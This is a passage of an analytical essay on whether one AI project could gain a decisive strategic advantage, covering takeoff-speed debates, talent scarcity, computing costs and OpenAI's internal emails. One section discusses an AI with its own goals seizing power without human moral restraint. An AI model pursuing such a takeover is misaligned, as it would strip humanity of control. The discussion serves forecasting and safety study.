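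That also makes some intermediate forecasts harder to interpret. Tom Davidson's model, which Scott Alexander discusses in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, predicts that it will take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. It predicts significantly superhuman AI within another year. A six-month lead would be only an eighth of that four-year period, but it would be half of the final year.

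Bostrom took his estimate of likely leads from six contests between the United States and the Soviet Union. The second country was about 49 months behind with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with putting a person in space, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. He concluded that a lead of a few months to a few years is typical. On that basis, two projects would almost never go through a fast takeoff together, a moderate takeoff could go either way, and a slow one would probably involve several projects. (By fast he meant hours, days or weeks, and by slow, decades at least.)

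Six cases is a small sample, and all of them are state programmes that involved large physical objects. Bostrom thought big software projects might be a better comparison, but he had no clear figures for them, because developers release software in instalments and rival products do different things. His nearest example was public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Academics discovered two of its most important methods in 1976 and 1978, but cryptographers working for the British government had known them since the early 1970s. A group can evidently hold a secret lead of several years in a mathematical idea, though in this case the lead did not stop others from finding the idea for themselves.

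### From a decisive lead to a permanent one

The United States had the only atom bombs from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, among others, favoured a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union, or the threat of one, to preserve this monopoly. In 1946 the American government proposed the Baruch Plan, a gentler approach that would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected it because the Soviet side could easily be outvoted. Bostrom says only that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one, but the case shows that a country can have a long lead in a powerful weapon and not use it to end the competition.

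He doubts that an AI would hold back in the same way. People and governments rarely stake everything on a gamble, they follow moral rules, and they are unsure how a seizure of power would turn out. An artificial agent might have no such rules, a goal for which more resources are always better, and a clearer view of its chances. So the last step in the argument is strongest when an AI with goals of its own is in charge, and weaker when the winner is a company with a board and a government above it. An AI's makers might also succeed in giving it values that rule out a takeover, as Yudkowsky hoped to do. (Plans in which a well-meaning project wins on purpose are a separate subject.)

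Bostrom was much less sure how large the winning project would be. Copying a human brain in software would take expensive equipment and many kinds of expertise, so he expected only well-funded projects to manage it. He thought AI might also need a very large programme, or that a small group might supply the last crucial idea after decades of published work. He did not rule out a lone hacker. A simple design and openly published research would both favour small teams. He also separated the people who build a system from the people who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and plant operators, but the US military, and ultimately an elected government, controlled it. If states saw a takeoff coming, he expected them to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close, so the single winner could be a government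 that had not built the system itself.

### Growth that everyone shares

Christiano became the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff after Hanson. According to AI Impacts, he defines a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Even doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the world economy's rate in recent decades. Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

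As a guest in Grace's reading group, he argued against a single winner. A technology, he said, is worth more the more widely people use it, so a small group with a good one normally sells or leases it. If the group keeps it back, the rest of the world does more research in total and overtakes the group. In wartime, countries share less for fear of strengthening the enemy, but they still form coalitions and pool what they have, which leaves at most a handful of factions. He also thought governments were more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm was to start seizing other people's. He allowed for one route to sudden power, however. If the world abruptly discovered that the ability to do AI research was worth more than almost anything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% of them. He thought this unlikely, and less likely the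 more openly people discussed it.

Grace added that even an AI that does more than all of humanity need not give anyone a decisive advantage. If thousands of organisations hire copies of it for their own purposes, no single agent has that advantage. This is probably the best form of the objection that AGI will come from an ecosystem of firms. On this view, one company may build the best system without thereby getting to decide what happens next.

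### Kokotajlo's reply

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave at least a 30% chance that one project could take over the world if it chose to.

He begins by arguing that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. One ship of a new type could sink a fleet of the old type, and modern fighters could shoot down planes 30 years older until they ran out of ammunition. Thirty years of progress would take 3 years if progress became 10 times faster, and 0.3 years if it became 100 times faster. A lead of 0.3 to 3 years might therefore be decisive.

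In Kokotajlo's toy model, one project can get that far ahead even if the others together produce far more innovations. Each project innovates at its own rate and either publishes or hoards its innovations. Every project can use everything public plus its own secrets, so the one with the most secrets has the most innovations to draw on.

In a hypothetical example, a leader makes 12 innovations a year and publishes none, while nine rivals each make 10, publish 9 and keep 1. The leader can then use 93 a year (81 public ones and its own 12), and each rival can use 82 (the 81 public ones and the 1 it kept). The leader's advantage over each rival grows by 11 a year, even though the rivals together make 90 innovations a year.

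On the same numbers, such a lead grows slowly when measured in time. A rival needs about seven weeks to gain 11 innovations, so each year of perfect secrecy adds about seven weeks to the lead. A lead of 0.3 years would take a little over two years to build, and a lead of 3 years would take 22. Kokotajlo would rightly object that this leaves out self-improvement, in which having more innovations makes a project innovate faster. The gap would then grow much faster, but the dispute between him and Christiano is about how much faster.

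Leaks matter even more. If secrets leak after a year on average, the leader holds about 12 at a time, each rival holds about 1, and the lead stops growing at 11 secrets. If innovation speeds up tenfold while secrets still last a year, the lead can grow to 110. If secrets also leak ten times faster, the lead is again limited to 11. Kokotajlo's argument therefore depends on progress speeding up while leaks do not. He expects this because the people and institutions keeping the secrets will be much the same as now, and because the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to make a bomb. He admits that England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but thinks secrets leak more from a whole economy than from one AI project. He was not very confident about any of this and wanted someone to study it properly.

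His arithmetic also contains an error. In the scenario that closes the essay, leaks and spying cut a one-year lead to six months, which he says would be like a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. At Christiano's range of 10 to 100 times the speed, six months is equivalent to 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead meets his own standard of 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times faster, so his conclusion holds only in the upper part of that range. His evidence also concerns countries, which have armies and factories. A single company 30 years ahead of everyone else would have the knowledge but not the armed forces.

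Christiano objected that a project that refuses to sell anything has less money than its rivals for computers and for other people's technology. Kokotajlo had pointed out that DeepMind ran for years without a profit, funded by its parent company. But in an economy that doubles every year or so, a backer who waits three years for a return falls far behind investors whose companies are selling. A leader can get round this by selling the use of its AI without revealing how it works, much as Google sells advertising beside its search results without publishing its ranking methods. A government could also tax the whole growing economy and spend the proceeds on one secret project, in which case the winner would be a state. Either approach would make a decisive lead more plausible.

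### One leading company in 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo published with four co-authors in April 2025, tells much the same story with dates. OpenBrain, an invented American company, is three to nine months ahead of its American competitors and uses its own models to speed up its research. As the models improve, OpenBrain keeps the best of them for internal use, and a lead of a few months comes to mean much more progress. The scenario is the clearest recent example of the single-leader version, but Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models, which keeps a Chinese project close behind. In both endings, the American AI makes a deal with the Chinese one instead of simply defeating it.

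The scenario depends on OpenBrain's research speeding up more than its rivals' does. If all the leading companies use about equally good AIs to do AI research, the companies speed up together and the gap in months stays roughly the same. Evidence that AI makes research faster is therefore not enough to show that one company will win. The leader would also have to speed up more than its rivals and keep the speed-up secret long enough for it to compound.

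Secrets get out when researchers resign, as well as through theft. When Jeff Dean and his colleagues left Google to found their startup, they took years of experience of what works and what doesn't. Bostrom expected AI to solve this problem for its owner, since an AI has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach. Until AI can do the work without researchers, a project's lead depends on keeping a fairly small number of people.

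## Scarce talent as a barrier

Someone who doubts that an AI will suddenly improve itself can still expect only a few projects to be capable of building AGI, because they think it needs new ideas that only a small number of researchers could have. In their view, those researchers gather in a handful of places because they like to work with one another and rich employers compete to hire them, so only projects in those places can succeed.

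The scarcity of talent is an argument that only a few projects could build advanced AI at first. It gives no reason to think that one project will be far ahead of the others. It supports the claim that the barrier will be a lasting one only if the ideas stay hard to copy after someone has found them, and ideas often don't. For example, teenagers now learn calculus at school, though it took Newton and Leibniz to invent it.

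### Yudkowsky's change of plan

Yudkowsky at first thought that building AI would take a great many people. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he wrote that a mind was "simply too complex to be developed by any one project" with realistic funding. He wanted volunteers to write the core of the system as open-source software, as they had with the operating system Linux, and an industry to grow up around it. After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he added a note saying that much of this was obsolete. A private research team would now design the AI, because he thought that he understood the problem better and that it might need fewer resources. He kept the old plan in case he was wrong.

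The following year, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described the talent barrier as a kind of graph. A line shows how intelligent researchers have to be to create AI. It starts far above any human but sinks slowly as computers improve, because more computing power makes the problem easier. A row of peaks below the line represents the best current AI projects, and somebody creates AI when the line sinks to the highest peak.

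The line then sinks to the second and third peaks. Yudkowsky expected that with vast computing power "any good hacker" might be able to build an AI, and that with still more, someone might do it by accident. So one of the earliest accounts of the talent barrier treated it as temporary.

He also found the barrier somewhat reassuring while it lasted. He opposed regulation partly because the brightest researchers would tend to have the most advanced projects, and he thought they were the most likely to get safety right. He thought that with too much computing power, a project that neglected safety could overtake the others, and humanity might then survive ten first-rank projects "but not a hundred". He left open how much differences in intelligence matter compared with funding or luck.

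In 2008, readers of Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Above-Average AI Scientists* argued about how much exceptional talent matters. Yudkowsky contrasted a person who could build a mind "reliably as an individual" with one who succeeds by luck as part of a mob. James Miller replied that most innovation consists of gradual improvement, for which fifty barely qualified people are worth more than one exceptional person. Carl Shulman thought this conflated two claims. Four geniuses with 200 competent assistants may well do better than six geniuses, but it doesn't follow that 2,000 competent programmers would do better than the four geniuses and their assistants. Miller suggested using salaries to settle how much individuals differ, but he didn't know whether any pure engineer had ever been paid fifty times as much as an average one.

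The Singularity Institute recruited on the assumption that candidates differ greatly in ability. When someone asked why it didn't look for staff at Google or Intel, Yudkowsky answered that these were "not nearly high-end enough" and that he wanted a very small group of people at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. A reader who had met plenty of olympiad contestants objected that he had met equally brilliant people at Google, and that skill at small, well-defined problems doesn't always carry over to research. *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, a post on the institute's strategy, described hosting such a team as a key part of the plan, though not obviously the right path.

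### Altman's fifty people

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" and thought they could get "many of the top ~50" people to work on it. A month later he suggested starting with a group of 7 to 10 and expanding from there. Musk agreed, and the plan led to OpenAI.

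Altman's two figures show how the talent argument leads to a small number of projects, although he didn't explain how he arrived at fifty or claim to know how many projects the world could support. Fifty people in teams of 7 to 10 make five to seven teams. If one project hires half of them, the other 25 can form only two or three more teams, so hiring also reduces the number of possible rivals.

The result is only as reliable as the figure of fifty people. If 500 people were good enough, they could form 50 to 71 teams of the same size, which is too many to call "a few".

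OpenAI's founders behaved as though talent was scarce. On 11 December 2015, the day they announced OpenAI, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone on the team a "massive" counteroffer. They gave each founding member another $100,000 a year and asked for a personal promise to ignore rival bids. In February 2016 Musk told his colleagues to do whatever it took to hire the best people in the world, or DeepMind would beat them.

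That month Musk also wrote that he was surprised AI researchers were taking so long to "figure out concepts". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied with a nearly complete statement of the talent argument, which OpenAI (2024) published years later during its legal fight with Musk. He wrote that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas", and that "Powerful ideas are produced by top people." He thought massive clusters of computers were well worth having but wrote that they "play a less important role". He added in brackets that computers might also be too slow, but nobody could tell.

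He soon gave that possibility much more weight. By July 2017 he was telling Musk that researchers would find the right algorithms if they had enough hardware, which is an argument about cost. He still thought OpenAI was short of "smart people trying out ideas", and he wanted to increase its staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020. A project that needs 200 people is much larger than a group of ten, even if only a few of the 200 have to be exceptional.

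### Counting the experts

The best-known figure from this period came from Element AI, a start-up in Montreal, which estimated that fewer than 10,000 people in the world could do serious AI research. The New York Times' *Tech companies go for broke on AI talent* reported the figure in October 2017, along with typical specialist pay of $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Two months later the Chinese internet company Tencent put the number of people at 200,000 to 300,000.

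Both estimates could be right, because Element AI and Tencent counted different people. Element AI later explained that its 10,000 were people who had been active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years, according to IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018). Tencent counted "researchers and practitioners", according to Slashdot's *Tencent Says There Are Only 300,000 AI Engineers Worldwide*, and gave little detail about how. But Tencent also thought that fewer than 1,000 people could steer the direction of AI research, Chen reported in *China's AI dreams stymied by shortage of talent*. The largest count came from Diffbot, a Californian company whose software searched CVs, staff pages, news articles and code repositories in several languages. Its total was 720,325, according to Xconomy's *Diffbot's A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine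 Learning Expertise*.

The last column of the table divides each count by ten, the larger of Altman's two team sizes.

| Who counts as talent | Number of people | Teams of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's "top" people, 2015 | About 50 | 5 |
| People able to steer AI research (Tencent, 2017) | Fewer than 1,000 | Fewer than 100 |
| People publishing and presenting at the cutting edge (Element AI, 2018) | About 5,000 | 500 |
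| People active at AI conferences in the past seven years (Element AI, 2017) | Fewer than 10,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| People with a doctorate since 2015 and AI and coding skills on LinkedIn (Element AI, 2018) | About 22,000 | 2,200 |
| The same, with a doctorate from any year | At most 90,000 | 9,000 |
| Researchers and practitioners (Tencent, 2017) | 200,000–300,000 | 20,000–30,000 |
| Anyone with machine-learning skills (Diffbot, 2018) | 720,325 | 72,000 |

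The largest figure is more than 14,000 times the smallest. Even similar-sounding counts can be hard to compare. Element AI's 2019 report found 22,400 conference authors, more than four times the previous year's 5,000, but it covered 21 conferences instead of three. The report put one year's growth at 19%, according to VentureBeat's *Global AI talent pool is growing but there's still a shortage* (2019), so most of the jump must have come from the wider search. BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada* noted that only about 4,000 of those authors had done work with a notable impact.

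The companies that produced these counts also had a commercial interest in them. Element AI sold to firms that might otherwise hire their own experts, and IndustryWeek pointed out that Element AI would benefit if those experts seemed rare. Element AI's chief executive, Jean-François Gagné, said he wanted governments and universities to train more people. Diffbot was advertising its search engine, so a large count suited it.

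These were reasonable attempts to measure how hard it was for a company to hire someone who could do machine learning. But the talent argument depends on how many people could find a missing idea, which none of them measured. Publication records are probably the nearest substitute, but they only identify people who have already had good ideas.

Ranking people is a flawed way to measure scarcity, because the top fifty always contains fifty people, however large the field becomes. If building AGI takes a fixed level of ability, more people should reach that level as the field grows. VentureBeat reported that the number of conference authors grew by 36% between 2015 and 2018. But Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher in Montreal, told The New York Times in 2017 that the shortage would not ease soon because a doctorate takes many years. Companies were also hiring away the teachers. Six of the University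 of Washington's twenty AI professors were on full or partial leave to work elsewhere. Still, a student who started a five-year doctorate in autumn 2017 would have finished in 2022, so a shortage of this kind can delay newcomers for some years but can't exclude them permanently.

### How the know-how spreads

Researchers who leave a company take their knowledge with them, but the company keeps it too, which isn't true of chips or money. When OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic, both companies had people who knew what OpenAI had learned. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Sutskever co-founded another, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024. Gathering the best people in one project may give it an early lead, but it also trains people who go on to found competitors.

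Hiring scarce talent has often meant publishing, too. Bergal's point that secretive organisations find it harder to recruit was already familiar inside OpenAI. In January 2016, Sutskever told Musk that it would be fine to stop sharing the science as AI got closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly "for recruitment purposes". Sharing the science also gave people outside OpenAI the kind of knowledge that was supposed to make this talent scarce.

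DeepSeek is the best-documented test of whether a team outside the established group can succeed. The Chinese company alarmed American investors in January 2025 with R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, examined the backgrounds of DeepSeek's researchers, starting from the 223 people credited on its five main technical papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, according to Zegart and Johnston's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*. They found that only 24% had any ties to the United States, and 63% of those had spent just one year there.

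This is strong evidence against the idea that everyone capable of frontier work was in a few Western laboratories. A government or donor that knew every leading researcher in London and San Francisco would not have known most of DeepSeek's staff.

The evidence that ability is not scarce is weaker. DeepSeek's 31 most important contributors averaged more than 1,500 citations in Zegart and Johnston's first count, so they were not beginners. In a later update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, Zegart and Johnston found that the 80 researchers who had ever had an American affiliation were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations. Most of the 80 now work in China. Some of their citations are a result of DeepSeek's success. The median for all its researchers rose from 249 to 681 between the two studies, partly because other scientists were citing its 2025 papers.

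DeepSeek was also following others. OpenAI had already shown that training a model to reason at length worked, which removed much of the risk of trying it. DeepSeek's example is therefore stronger evidence against a lasting talent barrier than against the claim that only a few teams can make such advances first.

### What people can't learn from a paper

A defender of the talent argument can accept all this and reply that the important knowledge was never in the papers. Much of it is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing the work and find it hard to write down. Papers also mostly leave out failed experiments. Anyone with high-school mathematics can follow the basic concepts of deep learning, as The New York Times explained in 2017, but real expertise also takes an intuition that some people in the field called "a dark art". Researchers learn from experience which results on a small model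 will hold on a large one, or why a training run has started to go wrong.

Pay is the usual evidence that such people are still rare. MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million* reported that OpenAI spent over $7 million of its $11 million budget on staff in 2016, its first full year, and that one researcher earned more than $1.9 million. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, although Meta disputed his account. Spread over four years, such a bonus would be $25 million a year, or fifty times the top of the pay range for a typical AI specialist in 2017, which is the ratio Miller had asked about.

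High pay doesn't prove that nobody else could do the job, though. Suppose a company is about to spend $10 billion on computing, and one candidate would make that spending 1% more effective than the next-best candidate would. The company could justify paying the better candidate up to $100 million extra, even though the two are almost equally good. If the budget were $100 million, the same difference would justify up to $1 million extra. This extra pay can therefore rise a hundredfold because budgets did, even if the skill is no rarer.

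Tacit knowledge also depends on money more directly. People learn to train a model on tens of thousands of chips by working for one of the few employers that have that many. If this is the main reason the know-how is scarce, then the talent shortage is largely a consequence of expensive computing, and it should ease wherever someone new can afford the chips.

Nobody can be sure they know how to make AGI until somebody has made it. Many people know the general approach, which is to train large networks on a lot of data and then improve them through practice on tasks. Far fewer, probably some thousands at most, have worked on the largest models and know the details that make the approach succeed. If AGI needs only more of the same, this smaller group is already spread across several companies in at least two countries. If it needs a new idea, as Sutskever thought in 2016, the idea could come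 from someone in neither group, but people who can test ideas on the largest machines are more likely to recognise a good one.

### When AI writes the code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a small team can do more. In Shulman's comparison, the four geniuses needed 200 assistants. If AI can do the assistants' work, four good researchers can start their own project without hiring 200 people. The projects of the early 2020s needed hundreds of staff, but the next ones might need closer to the 7 to 10 people Altman had in mind. The same number of exceptional people could then staff more projects.

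But writing code is only part of research. Someone still has to decide which experiment to run, notice when a surprising result is a mistake, and judge when to commit a very large budget to a single training run. If AI is good at programming but poor at these decisions, the people who make them well would become more valuable, because each could direct far more work. The leading laboratories would then have even more reason to bid for the same few researchers.

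That would change if AI also supplied the ideas. In July 2017 Sutskever predicted that within three years AI should prove a long-standing unproven theorem. If AI can produce ideas of that quality about how to build AGI, an outsider who can rent an AI with good research judgement doesn't need to recruit anyone from the top fifty. The skill needed to build AGI would then have fallen to the level of a good hacker, as Yudkowsky predicted, though he expected raw computing power to replace much of the thinking that AI would be doing.

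Whether scarce talent remains a barrier depends largely on whether outsiders can rent AI models that do research. If a laboratory keeps its best research model to itself, it can run as many copies of a scarce researcher as its computers allow, which would strengthen the hoarding in Kokotajlo's model. If laboratories sell access, or someone publishes a model nearly as good, human talent stops being much of a barrier, and a newcomer's main difficulty is paying for the computers to run the model.

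## Computing cost as a barrier

Until about 2017, many people who wrote about AGI expected the cost of computing to matter less every year. They expected that a student would eventually be able to afford a machine that once only a government could, so the price of computers might delay AI but wouldn't limit it to a few projects. Now, probably the most familiar reason for expecting few builders is that only a handful of projects can pay for enough computing. The people running OpenAI came to this view in private, mostly between June 2017 and December 2018.

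### Waiting for cheaper computers

Early forecasts used the brain to estimate how much computing advanced AI would need. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 100,000 trillion operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated a thousandth of that. Engineers had already programmed robots to do the retina's job, so he worked out how much computing that took and scaled it up to the whole brain.

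The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations a second. Bostrom applied Moore's law, which he took to mean that processor speed doubles every 12 to 18 months. At that rate, the best supercomputers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008, and the higher figure between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for machines that fast.

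Bostrom concluded that even massive extra funding would buy only a modest increase in computing power. The US government had ordered a machine twice as fast as the record holder for $94 million, in effect paying that much to get the extra speed 12 to 18 months early. Bostrom also mentioned a project that hoped to get 10 trillion operations a second from the idle computers of 100,000 volunteers. He thought a brain simulation should be easy to divide up and might one day run across the internet in the same way, which could give volunteers more computing power than a national laboratory.

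At the price of that government machine, enough computing to match Moravec's estimate for the brain would have cost about $3.1 billion in 1997. If the price halves every 18 months, it falls to $31 million in 2007, $300,000 in 2017 and $3,000 in 2027. Bostrom didn't trust Moore's law much beyond 2012, but anyone who did would have expected thousands of organisations to own that much computing by now.

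Nobody knew how much computing AGI would take. The online essay *Slowing Moore's Law* gives a range of 10^18 to 10^43 operations a second for simulating a particular brain in software. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, each factor of ten takes five years, so the range covers about 125 years. But this uncertainty was about when AGI would arrive. Whatever the right number was, the same fall in prices that let the richest project afford that much computing would let the others afford it some years later.

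A few people could see that chip production was concentrated even while chips themselves were spreading everywhere. Bostrom noted that a modern chip factory might cost over $2 billion, and *Slowing Moore's Law* pointed out that many of the most advanced factories were in Taiwan, where a war with China could interrupt supplies to the rest of the world.

### Less understanding required

Yudkowsky considered cheap computing a bad development. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) returns to his 2001 argument that better hardware makes AI easier to build, this time arguing that it reduces how much a researcher has to understand. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence through a vast amount of trial and error, without any understanding. He saw no reason why more computing would make an AI safer.

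He summarized the argument in a joke, "Moore's Law for Mad Science", which *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* quotes: every 18 months, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point. At that rate, the minimum would fall from 160 to 130 in 45 years, and the share of people who meet it would rise from about one in 30,000 to about one in 44. The figures shouldn't be taken literally, but the joke implies that many people will be able to build advanced AI.

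It also made him doubtful about regulation. He could imagine institutions keeping track of the few enormously expensive machines that counted as supercomputers in 2008, but laptops would eventually be as powerful. Governments can guard plutonium because it is rare, whereas the computing hardware needed for AI was already in people's phones and dishwashers. He compared the situation to a world in which cars and ships ran on enriched uranium before anyone had thought of a chain reaction, so that people lacked only the knowledge to build a bomb.

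The same chapter describes a scenario that now looks more like a forecast, in which somebody builds a promising prototype, attracts $100 million of venture capital and spends it on a thousand times more computing. Yudkowsky doubted, without much confidence, that this would buy a thousand times the intelligence. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzees' brains, which suggested to him that a small increase in hardware could sometimes produce a large gain in intelligence. He presented the scenario as one of several ways that AI might improve suddenly, and didn't discuss who would have the $100 million.

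One witness told Canada's parliament that people used to see no real way to regulate AI because anybody could build it on a laptop in a garage (openparliament.ca). The witness said this was no longer true at all, because systems now cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

### Hardware waiting for an idea

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) considered what would happen if the computers were ready long before the software. They took up an argument by Moravec and others that computers as powerful as a brain will be cheap within decades, that somebody will write the software within twenty years of that, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

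The middle step was the weak one. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about the paper, Sandberg observed that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. Good ideas might take time, in which case 10,000 people working for one year probably can't do what 1,000 people can do in ten.

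If hardware is the main limit on AI, the first human-level AI will need roughly the biggest computer that anyone can afford. Its owner will have little computing power left to run extra copies, and later progress can go only about as fast as new machines arrive. If software is the main limit, computers will already have improved past the necessary level by the time someone finds the right idea. Sandberg called this surplus computing power a "hardware overhang". Whoever finds the idea can immediately run many copies of the AI, or a much bigger or faster version. An early breakthrough should therefore be fairly gradual and a late one sudden. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a breakthrough that is both late and smooth.

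The number of projects that could build advanced AI depends on whether hardware or software is the limit. When hardware is the limit, only the owners of the largest machines can take part at first. If the software idea instead arrives 15 years after the first adequate supercomputer, and computing has halved in price every 18 months, the same money buys about a thousand times as much computing. The owner of the biggest machine could run a thousand copies, but an organisation with a thousandth of that budget could still run one. Only secrecy about the idea would then keep outsiders from building advanced AI.

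Salamon (2011), who worked at the Singularity Institute, wrote that most AI researchers suspected software would be the obstacle. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) still listed "computing overhang" and self-improvement as two things that could make the transition from human to machine control sudden.

Sandberg worried that a sudden transition would give the first mover a large advantage and tempt projects to cut corners on safety. One remedy would be to slow Moore's law deliberately so that less surplus computing power built up, but he asked who would want to do that.

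### The change inside OpenAI

On 12 June 2017 Sutskever sent Musk the first of his planned fortnightly updates, in another of the emails that OpenAI published. Most of the first page was about computing. A project can use extra computers to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment faster. Sutskever wrote that big, fast experiments accounted for 95% of progress, though he gave no source for the figure, which is presumably an impression. Until recently, a large cluster had been useful only for running more experiments. "For this reason," he wrote, "an academic lab could compete with Google."

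Suppose an experiment takes 1,000 days on one machine. A company with 100 machines could run 100 such experiments at once, but if it can't split an experiment across machines, it would wait as long for the first result as a university with one machine. If it can split the experiment across all 100, it gets the result in ten days.

Chips typically share the work by each keeping a copy of the network and processing different examples. They then combine their corrections, and every copy makes the same adjustment before the next batch. This saves time only if combining the corrections is quick compared with calculating them. By 2017 several groups had made it quick enough. Facebook had trained an image-recognition model on 256 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that most AI projects use) almost 256 times as fast as on one, though the GPUs needed specially fast connections.

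Sutskever concluded that the smallest cluster a competitive project needed was now 10 to 100 times larger than before. This was already affecting OpenAI's work on the video game Dota 2. A single experiment on a simplified, one-on-one version used more than 1,000 processor cores, and experiments on the full game would need to be at least ten times larger. Sutskever wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the least expensive way to make sure computing was not a constraint.

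In a 1998 paper, Bostrom correctly predicted that brain-like computation would be easy to divide among many processors, and concluded that volunteers might supply them. But the processors had to exchange results constantly over very fast connections, which favoured projects that could put thousands of them in one building. A rich project could now buy a hundredfold increase in computing power immediately, instead of paying $94 million for a doubling.

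A month later Sutskever explained what he thought this meant for building AGI. Breakthroughs, he argued, had tended to come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of longer experiments. A project's computers therefore determine how large a model it can sensibly try. He compared AI to particle physics, where cleverness cannot make up for an accelerator that is too small.

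He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's laboratory 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year, and would still have left OpenAI with a twentieth of Google Brain's supply. Spending would then have to grow exponentially each year, although he said, without explaining why, that he had "reason to believe" AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware. If he was right, perhaps a few dozen companies and governments could have paid for it.

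The last item on Sutskever's list was to "Lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage." That goal is hard to reconcile with his prediction that AI chips would become ten times faster every year for four or five years. If prices per chip had stayed the same, the computing power of his $12 million cluster would have cost $1,200 by 2021. Chips actually improved far more slowly, but at the rate he predicted, a project couldn't keep its advantage just by making one large purchase. Sutskever's solution was exclusive access to a chip that Cerebras, a start-up, was designing. He considered the chip far ahead of Google's and thought that sole access to it would put OpenAI far ahead of the competition.

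The need for money soon changed the kind of organisation OpenAI planned to be. On 13 July, its co-founder Greg Brockman and Musk discussed a merger with Cerebras, and then whether OpenAI should remain a non-profit. A week later Brockman proposed three stages: a non-profit until the end of 2017, then a for-profit company doing research and hardware, and finally a "Government project", with two question marks for the date. By January 2018 he was reporting that rich people had some appetite for donating and a very large appetite for investing.

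Musk was more pessimistic, writing that month that everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance" without dramatic action. In December 2018, after he had left the board, Altman told him that OpenAI was working on a deal to move its computing from Google to Microsoft. Until then, OpenAI had relied on Google, the competitor it most feared, for at least some of its computing. Musk replied on 26 December that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant in the contest with Google at 0%.

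OpenAI chose which of these emails to publish, and it had a reason to show that it needed investors' money. But Musk, who was suing OpenAI over its turn to investors, had himself argued for huge spending more strongly than anyone else. The evidence from both sides agrees on the need for huge spending, even though their interests conflict.

At the trial in spring 2026, Sutskever testified that progress in AI takes a big computer "because the brain is a big computer", with a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion connections (O'Brien, 2026, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*). Forecasters in the 1990s had used similar numbers to argue that everyone would eventually have enough computing. Altman testified that right after the victory over a top Dota player in August 2017, Musk said they needed to get more serious and find far more capital. The jury decided that Musk had sued too late,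 so it did not rule on his main accusations.

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified that OpenAI had told Microsoft more data and computing would make its systems far more powerful, and that most people at Microsoft were very sceptical. Microsoft could have afforded such a project long before then. In 2018 a newcomer needed a lot of money and the belief that spending it would work, and the belief was probably scarcer. As the business professor Karan Girotra told O'Brien, AI is no longer a speculative investment. Success therefore made it more expensive to enter the field, but also greatly increased the number of people willing to fund new projects.

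### From private belief to public evidence

Outsiders could see the trend by May 2018, when Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published *AI and Compute* on OpenAI's website. They found that the training compute of the largest AI systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years would have given only about a sevenfold increase. Better chips couldn't account for most of the growth, so developers must have been using more chips for longer, at greater expense.

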